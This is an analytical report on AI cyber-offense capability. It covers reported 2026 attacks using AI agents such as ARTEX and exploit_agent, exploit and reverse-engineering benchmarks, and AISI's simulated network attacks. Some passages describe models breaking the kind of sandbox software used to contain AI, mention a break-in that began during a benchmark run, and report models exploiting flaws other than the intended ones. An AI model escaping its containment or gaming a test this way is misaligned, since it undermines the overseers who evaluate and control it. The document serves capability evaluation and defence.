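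Google reported in May 2026 that criminals had used a language model to find a zero-day in a popular administration tool and write the exploit. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, Google thinks it may have found the flaw in time to prevent mass exploitation.

In November, Google described exploit_agent, software it had found on a server left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that exploit_agent compared web applications before and after a patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims. This is unusually direct evidence of AI use, because investigators had the attacker's tools. The evidence of the attacker's identity is much weaker. Comments in a configuration file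 were in Russian, and Google has not named anyone.

### ARTEX and the attacks on governments

Many of the attacks in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a free tool for testing network security that a user published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the operator supplies a target and a goal, and AI agents plan the attack, carry it out and report back.

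Microsoft said Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to compromise the IT company ConnectWise. Singh (2026) reports in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* that the group tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organizations, at up to 2,900 attempts per minute. Most attempts failed, but some intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. China rejected the attribution. ConnectWise agreed with it, but relied partly on Microsoft's analysis, so its agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

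For the attacks on governments, officials have generally been more willing to say that AI was involved than to say who was responsible:

- **European Commission.** It detected an attack on 22 October and later confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) adds that, according to Politico, the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as ARTEX. The Commission declined to name a culprit.
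- **Canada.** The government said on 30 November that malicious activity in its networks appeared to involve AI tools. It did not identify the attackers or link the activity to the European attack, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). One breach, of a system for export permits, affected 4,600 people or organizations and 125,000 documents, as BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports.
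- **United Kingdom.** Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same day that AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department. WXXI News' account of his remarks includes neither a culprit nor technical evidence.
- **United States.** On 4 December, the New York Times cited US officials who suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against several agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the FBI's public alert about ARTEX did not connect it to these breaches, and that Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not show who carried them out. China denied involvement.

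Speed alone would be poor evidence that an attacker used AI, since an ordinary script can also try thousands of passwords a minute. Investigators have stronger evidence when they recover the tool or see an attacker adapt to each response across several stages. The public statements from Canada and Britain don't show which kind of evidence those governments have.

### Which premises still hold

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's premise that attackers had made only limited use of AI is now out of date. It held for a while, and in March 2026 Mandiant still did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. But by early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

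AI assistance also now offers more than the modest gains in speed found in their chatbot study, and attackers can download the agent software instead of building it. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with limited skills run complex operations, according to Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*. The public evidence for this is weaker than for the gain in speed, because the ARTEX users Microsoft has named include several state groups that were already skilled.

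Their central claim, that ability is only one part of risk, has held up well. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, and that many of its victims had weak passwords, exposed credentials or unpatched software. A model could therefore do great damage even if it scored poorly on a test of browser exploits.

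Access and cost also matter. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Mandiant has investigated thieves who broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models, in some cases running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Attackers would have little reason to do this if capable models were free and easy to access.

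These attacks suggest that testers should measure how quickly a model turns a patch into an exploit, how many targets one operator can handle, and how often defenders notice. ExploitBench gives a model the published fix, much as exploit_agent did, but its target is far harder to exploit than a typical web application. It therefore cannot show how well a model does against the easy targets that attackers choose most often.

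### When the same ability helps defenders

Defenders also use AI to find flaws. Microsoft researchers used an AI system to investigate the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and submitted 59 bug reports. Developers had accepted 38 fixes at the time of Microsoft's summary. Each fix can stop attackers from using a flaw they might otherwise have found first, but only on machines that install it. On machines that don't, attackers can exploit the flaw as an N-day, a vulnerability that is already publicly known.

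Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a fix into an exploit and a company takes 30 days to install it, so the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 29 days. A browser that updates itself within a day is not exposed. If AI also doubles the number of fixes, the slow company is exposed twice as often.

The one-day figure is realistic for some flaws. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) records attackers exploiting a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a product that controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. But that is only one month, and the count does not show how many of the exploits involved AI.

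Faster patching would help, but it can also disrupt services. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that rapid fixes often force governments to suspend services (The Canadian Press, *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase*, 2026). Technology experts blamed rushed patching for an hours-long halt to flights across the United States and for banking outages (Daily Sabah, *EU confirms it was targeted in cyberattack through use of AI tools*). AI can also waste defenders' time. After two flaws in the web programming language PHP became public in October, security teams had to check hundreds of AI-generated exploits that did not work.

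A capability test can measure how quickly a model writes an exploit, but not how quickly users install patches. A developer that counts defensive benefits when it estimates residual risk therefore needs evidence about how quickly the affected software is patched. The case for that benefit is much stronger for a self-updating browser than for factory equipment that can go months without a patch. Defenders who get access first, as OpenAI planned for some of Astra's abilities, gain a head start only if they use that access to get fixes installed.

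### What records of attacks leave out

Known AI-driven attacks probably underrepresent careful attackers, because investigators can count only the attacks that somebody detects. The ones they have found were often conspicuous. ARTEX does not try to hide by default, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that later tools may be stealthier. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server open. Sophos considers AI use difficult to prove, but it had one clear case because the attackers left their development tools on a device it could examine.

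AI developers also mainly see what happens on their own services. Anthropic can examine accounts that use Claude, but it can't examine models running on an attacker's own computer, such as some of those exploit_agent used. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so the cases don't show how common each type of misuse is.

The companies also have commercial interests. Alongside its November findings, Google recommended using AI for defence, including its own Gemini models. The findings may still be correct, and a company gains little by admitting that criminals misuse its product. But outsiders usually cannot check the logs behind an attribution or an estimate such as Anthropic's 80–90%.

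Past attacks are least useful for judging new abilities. Most of the examples from Google DeepMind's 12,000 cases came from attackers asking a chatbot for help, and nobody could have used them to measure how well a later model would run an attack by itself. DeepMind planned to keep updating its set of attack chains for this reason, but an update can include a new kind of attack only after someone has tried it. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers unprecedented dangers, so the absence of similar incidents is weak evidence that a model is below it.

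## Automated benchmarks

Evaluators give each new model a fixed set of tasks that software can grade without an expert, to measure abilities that past attacks do not reveal. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four public benchmarks of this kind (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench) and two of its own. The six benchmarks cover different parts of an attacker's work and define success differently, so a score of 40% on one may be more alarming than 80% on another.

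### CTF sets and CVE-Bench

CTF tasks are the simplest to mark because the grader only checks whether the model's string matches the hidden one. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute.

CVE-Bench is closer to real software. Its 40 tasks use web applications with critical flaws from the CVE catalogue, the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities. The model succeeds if it achieves a concrete effect, such as reading a protected file or copying a database. Lee and Brumley consider this essentially a single step, much simpler than attacking a browser engine.

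OpenAI used CVE-Bench and an internal CTF set to assess whether earlier models had reached its High threshold. It retired both for Astra because they are saturated, meaning models now score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find a flaw. The model receives the source code of a large program, a pointer to the relevant files, the type of flaw and the kind of crash to expect. It does not learn where the flaw is. Within 90 minutes, it has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and its instructions forbid fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of random inputs until something breaks. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, describe 344 such tasks in V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine SpiderMonkey, and the Linux kernel. (This is a different Lee from the one behind ExploitBench.)

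To check an answer, the grader runs the input on the vulnerable version of the program, the version with the fix, and the latest version. A language model then reads the output and judges whether the crash came from the intended flaw. Causing that crash is enough to pass, so a model can do well without writing an exploit.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where SEC-bench Pro stops. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix. It has to turn this into an exploit that runs code on a separate target machine and retrieves a secret string that no legitimate user could reach. Partial progress earns no credit. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

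After a model retrieves the string, a second AI agent reviews the record of the attempt and rejects it if the model used a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 strings but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time, retrieved 226 and used the intended flaw for 157. In the other cases, the model had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it concluded that the intended flaw was unexploitable and looked for another. The rule makes comparisons between models cleaner, but an attacker could use any flaw, so in this respect the official score understates the danger.

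The ExploitGym score overstates a model's capability in another respect, because Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment with standard defences switched off. With the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Anyone who quotes an ExploitGym score therefore needs to know whether the defences were on.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, because they do not have a reference exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. A failure can therefore mean that the model is too weak or that the task has no solution. Across all runs, including some that lasted six hours, models solved 239 tasks, or 27%.

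OpenAI ran a later, 869-task version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline throughout. This makes it harder for the model to cheat or get out of the environment, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in began during an ExploitGym run.

### How ExploitBench scores partial progress

ExploitBench divides its ladder into 16 capability flags in five tiers, with Tier 1 at the top.

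| Tier | What the model has shown it can do | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the faulty function and the faulty lines | 2 |
| 4 | Make the vulnerable version misbehave or crash where the fixed one does not | 3 |
| 3 | Forge objects and read and write memory inside V8's confined region | 4 |
| 2 | Find out where things are in memory, and read and write outside the region | 5 |
| 1 | Redirect the program and run its own code | 2 |

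The grader tests each ability directly. To check that an exploit can read memory outside the confined region, it puts a random number there, gives the exploit the address and compares the exploit's answer with the number. The exploit must pass this test three times with memory rearranged. To prove it can run code, the exploit must rename the program's main thread to a random string, which JavaScript alone cannot do. In Lee and Brumley's main runs, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses that a model had leaked or guessed, and none earned credit.

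OpenAI pools the flags from five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ends in code execution, the model gets all 16 flags for that flaw. The score is the total number of flags earned divided by the maximum possible, which is 16 times the number of flaws. For example, if a model earns 16, 8 and 4 flags on three flaws, it scores 28 out of 48, or 58%, although it achieved code execution on only one of them.

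A model that earned all nine flags in Tiers 3 to 5 on every flaw would score 56% without ever escaping the confined region. Its score would be almost the same as in the example, but it could not have attacked anyone. Kang and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs that reach Tier 2 or Tier 1. A score of 100% is unambiguous, because the model must have earned the code execution flag on every flaw.

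Pooling attempts shows the most a model can do, not how reliably it does it. This is reasonable for exploits, since attackers can retry and can see when an exploit has worked.

In May 2026, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while none of the eight publicly available models did so on any flaw in the standard setup. Less than four months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had achieved it on all 41, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The two runs differ in the number of attempts and the software around the model, but these differences probably explain only part of such a large gain.

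### Programs without source code

All the benchmarks built on V8 or Linux supply source code, which attackers often lack. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government catalogue in which 46.5% of the flaws used in real attacks come from vendors that do not release their source. Without the source, an attacker has only the binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs, and must work out from it what the program does, which is known as reverse engineering.

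SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering with 19 unpublished programs that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing from scratch. The programs include network software, games, file compressors, firmware and harmless imitations of malware. Spence and colleagues compiled them in different ways and wrapped some in protective layers, producing 262 binaries with six tasks each. The model might have to reconstruct a secret network protocol well enough to talk to the server, or undo everything a piece of malware did without damaging the user's files. Software marks each task, and a binary counts as solved only if the model passes all six.

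The protective layers greatly reduce most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 tasks out of six on comparable unprotected binaries and 0.32 on protected ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 4.69 to 2.50, while Astra's fell by only 0.10.

On SRE-Bench, unlike ExploitBench, the best of several attempts is a generous measure, because a private grader checks which attempt is right, while a person who has only the binary may not be able to tell. Astra solved 88.0% of the binaries on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, but it had both right and wrong attempts at 69 of them.

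OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 tasks that resemble capture-the-flag challenges but use real software of the kind that helps contain AI models. The targets are runtimes (which execute code), parsers (which read files), and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. The model receives the source code and must break in and recover a string. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, which the model could not have read about. Astra beat four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies. Sol beat one runtime. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these layers alone.

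### The latest scores

OpenAI published most of the scores in this table when it launched Astra. The Sandbox Bench results come from the system card, and the Opus 5.5 result comes from Spence and colleagues. OpenAI tested its own models without production safeguards.

| Benchmark | What the score counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Flags earned | 78.5% | 100% | Opus 5: 70% |
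| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | Code execution | 5.5% | 39.0% | None given |
| ExploitGym | Exploits of the intended flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% | Fable 5.1: 30.4%; Opus 5: 22.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Flaws triggered | 79.1% | 85.4% | None given |
| SRE-Bench | Binaries solved in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | Opus 5.5: 82.1% |
| Sandbox Bench | Targets beaten | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | None given |

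OpenAI gives no cyber scores for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it lists the model elsewhere in the same announcement. Lee and Brumley tested the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, where it never achieved code execution. Wang and colleagues tested it on ExploitGym, where it solved 12 tasks.

OpenAI's table misleadingly compares Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench with 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The 12.5% matches the result that Spence and colleagues obtained in their public setting, which had safeguards on and limits on time and steps. Astra's 88.0% comes from an internal setting without safeguards or those limits. In the public setting, Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 binaries, largely because it often refused. It solved 82.3% of those 181, still far ahead of Opus 5. Spence and colleagues also tested the newer Opus 5.5 in the internal setting, where it came within six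 percentage points of Astra.

A benchmark score can depend as much on the test setup as on the model. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 two hours per ExploitGym task, and it solved 13.4% of them. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 25.95% for the same model in June, based on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI limited tokens instead of time in its later tests of Astra. If it also did so in June, that may explain much of the gap. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, reached 39.5%. A general model's score can therefore be well below what its developer could achieve with some specialisation.

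### When a model remembers the answer

In one ExploitBench task, Astra received a description of the flaw CVE-2023-6702 and its fix, but failed to write a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its own code. The old version of V8 in the test presumably still contained both flaws. OpenAI cites this case as an example of the contamination it suspects.

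Lee and Brumley had considered memorization. An exploit copied from a website often contains memory addresses from someone else's computer, so it fails when the grader rearranges memory. But a model can still remember a flaw and write a new exploit for it. The grader confirms that code ran but doesn't check which flaw made that possible. ExploitGym uses a second agent to check this, but that agent has to make a judgement, and Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges because they consider them biased and inaccurate.

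Spence and colleagues tried to measure how much familiarity with a program helps models. They gave two models, Sol and GPT-5.5, the same compression task with three programs. One was a version of gzip, a widely used public compressor, with about 200 changed lines. Both models solved all eight variants of the task with gzip, taking about ten minutes and costing roughly $2 to $3 per variant. With a large private program, Sol solved seven variants and GPT-5.5 solved three, at what the researchers estimate was 10 to 30 times the cost and time. A small private program of about 1,100 lines was as easy as gzip, so the program must be both private and realistically large for the test to be hard.

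Remembering old flaws is partly a legitimate skill. Human exploit writers also learn from them, and an attacker can use any flaw they remember against unpatched software. Contamination is a problem mainly when someone treats the score as evidence about zero-days, which a model cannot have read about.

To avoid testing a model on flaws it may have seen in training, evaluators usually use flaws disclosed after its training data ends. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, although one copy of OpenAI's table lists 11.5% for Sol. Astra also found two zero-days during these runs and used them in its exploits, so it did not always rely on the flaw it was given.

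Contamination may explain much less of the drop from 100% to 39.0% than a direct comparison would imply, because the two scores measure different things. The 100% pools five attempts at each flaw. The 39.0% appears to be the share of single attempts that ended in code execution, since Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) describes the results of a later run that way. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed with probability 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. The true figure would be lower because some flaws are harder than others. The same calculation for Sol gives about 25%, far below its 78.5% on the old flaws, though the older score includes partial credit.

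In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae reports that the two models achieved code execution in 53.5% and 50.5% of attempts, respectively, on flaws from the same three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 31.5% in this comparison, down from its earlier 39.0%, so OpenAI had probably changed the test or the setup. Infobae says the flaws came from V8 and Chrome, whereas the September set covered only V8. The November figures can be compared with one another but not with September's.

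A set of recent flaws also goes out of date. A model trained on data from the autumn of 2026 could have read about the June flaws, so developers need to collect new ones for each generation of models. Private programs and undisclosed zero-days stay useful longer, but only if nobody leaks them. Spence and colleagues keep their binaries private and run other people's models on them.

### When the grader is wrong

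A grader has to decide whether a crash came from the intended flaw, and simple rules do this badly. On the V8 tasks in SEC-bench Pro, a rule that accepted any crash would have credited GPT-5.5 with 58 flaws, but only 49 of those crashes came from the intended flaw. A stricter and widely used rule accepts an input only if it crashes the program before the fix and not after. Lee and colleagues found that this rule rejected 204 of 464 valid successes. It affected the strongest models most, rejecting 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 successes on Linux. One reason is that an input that triggers the intended flaw can still crash the fixed program by triggering a related flaw.

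Lee and colleagues' AI judge did much better. Of the successes it accepted, 99.1% were real, and it accepted 97.2% of all real successes. They report no errors on the two browser engines.

OpenAI, however, ran the May version of the benchmark, whose 183 tasks are all in those two engines, and concluded that the public grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause. It called the result an "error ceiling". If a grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, even a perfect model scores 90%, and a better model may show no improvement. OpenAI added another agent that reads the model's work and checks whether repairing the intended source files makes the input harmless. It also sent this change to the maintainers, so the two assessments may concern different versions of the grader. Astra's 85.4% comes from OpenAI's improved version and is not directly comparable with scores from the public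 one.

### Saturation and AISI's time horizon

The score of OpenAI's models on CTF tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. That leaves at most 24 percentage points for further improvement, and some of the remaining tasks may be faulty or impossible. Another equally large jump in ability would therefore produce a much smaller rise in the score. ExploitBench also became saturated within months of its publication. Astra scored 100% on it, and a model twice as good would get the same score.

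The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's cyber time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Researchers usually estimate the horizon by timing experts on the tasks, or asking them how long the tasks would take, and then testing the model on each task. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the expert's time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

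Suppose a hypothetical model's fitted chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*/4). The model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 50% horizon is four hours.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster rate. The February figure covers the whole period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so newer results changed AISI's estimate of an existing trend. They do not show that progress nearly doubled in speed during those three months. METR, a non-profit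 research group, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering.

AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes its time horizon estimates conservative. Even so, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend predicted and solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The tasks were therefore too short to show the length at which these models' success rates fall to 80%, which is how the horizon is measured.

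If the invented curve keeps its shape, a model with an 80% horizon of 100 hours solves 96% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 400 hours solves 99%. If the longest tasks in the test are ten 16-hour tasks, both models will most likely solve all ten, and the test will not show the fourfold difference in their horizons. AISI said that without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon reliably. It could not tell whether the two real models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

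Adding longer tasks would fix this, but they take a lot of work to produce. Someone has to build a task that takes an expert weeks, and ideally an expert then spends those weeks doing it.

### What high and low scores can support

A low score can reflect weak elicitation rather than a lack of ability. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries on a single attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at the maximum setting. When a model still fails at the highest effort, with a large budget, good tools and no refusals, the low score is good evidence that it lacks the ability.

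The number of tasks in a benchmark limits what its results can show. Suppose a model fails on all 20 flaws in a test. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail on all of them about 5% of the time, so the result cannot rule out that rate with confidence. A rate that low may be reassuring if an attacker needs one particular flaw, but less so if the attacker can try hundreds and needs only one to work.

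A high score is evidence only that the model can do the benchmark's tasks under the test conditions. Lee and Brumley point out, for instance, that ExploitBench does not require the model to add a useful payload that security software would miss. Contamination and grading errors make the result less certain still, so a high score is mainly a reason to run harder tests.

Because Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI tested it on newer flaws, where it still did far better than Sol. OpenAI also had its own experts and the testing firm Irregular use the model on real software.

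## Simulated attacks on whole networks

A score of 100% on ExploitBench shows only that a model can attack one program on one machine at a time. A cyber range tests the whole process of attacking a company's network, where an intruder usually has to get through several machines. The intruder looks around from the first machine, finds a password or a flaw that opens the second, gains administrator rights there, and continues until they reach their target.

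AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that even expert-level CTF tasks test skills in isolation. In a cyber range, the model gets a starting machine and a goal, and has to work out the steps in between. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to fix errors caused by their own actions.

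Small failure rates compound over a long attack. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each step of a 32-step attack right would complete about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). If it could retry each failed step once with a different method, again with a 95% chance of success, it would complete about 92%. A model that repeats the same failed command gains nothing from the second try, so recovering from failure can matter more than skill at any one step.

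### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small corporate network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Most of that lead came from the three finished runs, which account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6.

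Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that the attack has seven steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result does not show whether it could attack the industrial equipment. Ranges generally have this weakness, because a model that cannot get past one step is not tested on the steps that follow.

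AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Test results may therefore be out of date by release if a developer keeps training a model after it is tested.

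Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The models also started with access to the network. AISI therefore limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks that an attacker has already entered.

### How the token budget changes the result

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on these ranges, 40 times the 2.5 million per task in its time horizon tests. The count covers what the model reads as well as what it writes, so a long attack uses tokens quickly.

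*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether five models were still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached the limit. Three were. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stalled early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, though short of all 32 steps.

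The researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget, from 50 million to 100 million tokens, and considered growth weak if it was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a 32-step range, that threshold is about a tenth of a step over the doubling. With five runs per model, one extra step in one run raises the average by a fifth of a step, so a single step can be enough for a model to count as still improving. Levelling off is more informative because it implies that no run got any further in the second half of its budget, although runs that had already finished had no steps left to gain.

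In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the budget limit, and in May it expected recent models to gain from even larger budgets. That may be true of most models, but the newer Mythos checkpoint's results on this range give little support for it.

A tester who reports results at only one budget leaves out part of the risk. McFadyen and colleagues explain that results at high budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, while those at low budgets show what attackers with fewer resources could. AISI's next range made it clearer how much money separates the two.

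### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites a secondary summary, the NCSC did not find a complete route.

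Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a Windows network in three separately managed parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software. The model starts without a login for the Windows network, on a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It has to recover the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

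AISI told the models only the goal. In the results it published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had a 100% success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, was almost three times as fast and cost well under half as much. Its median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The cyber range was already saturated on success rate when AISI first published results from it.

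GPT-6.2 Astra's figures work out at about $2.30 per million tokens, so a budget of 100 million tokens would cost about $230, which most criminal groups could afford. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the same price per token, it would have used about 22 million tokens, nearly nine times the limit of 2.5 million in AISI's time horizon tests. Under that limit, AISI would probably have recorded the model as failing at Zero Energy every time.

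The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen on its previous ranges. AISI's technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's determination that both models are Critical.

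### What a dozen runs can establish

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that a model always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds twelve times in a row with probability *p*¹². This probability falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 74%. A conventional 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so 74% is the lower limit for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same method gives these intervals for the other results:

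| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

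The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap between 26% and 65%, so the rise from three successes to six may be due to chance. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint probably is better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but these runs are not enough to conclude that its success rate doubled. GPT-5.5's count is also uncertain, because Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten runs, while AISI's May post reports three.

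An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the true rate is 7%, the bottom of the interval, that chance falls to about 30%. In a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI excluded this run, which is reasonable if the problem was unrelated to the model's performance. Counting it as a failure would reduce the lower limit from 72% to about 62%.

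The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be chance. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, the upper confidence limit on its success rate would be about 71%, which is below the lower limit for either Astra model.

However, all of these intervals describe only what would happen if AISI ran the same model on the same network again. Zero Energy is a sample of one company network, however many times the models attack it. If every successful run depended on the same mistake in Zero Energy's setup, 12 runs would be no better evidence about other networks than one run.

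### How the conditions affected the Zero Energy result

AISI misconfigured a router in the setup, which let the models fake connections from inside the network. They could then reach internal services and domain controllers, the servers that check logins, without first breaking into outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise" in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

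The result therefore overstates the models' ability to break in from outside. It is much better evidence of what they can do once inside. Real intruders often start inside the network too, for instance after an employee opens a malicious attachment. Such an intruder may also have the employee's login, which the models did not have.

The absence of human defenders pushes the result in the same direction. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or responded to them. How much this matters depends on how soon a company acts on its alerts. At its median time, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish an attack begun at 6 p.m. on a Friday by 9:30 on Saturday morning, and the slower GPT-6 Astra would finish by Sunday lunchtime. A company that doesn't read its alerts until Monday is hardly better defended than Zero Energy was, while one with a night shift might stop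 the attack within the first hour.

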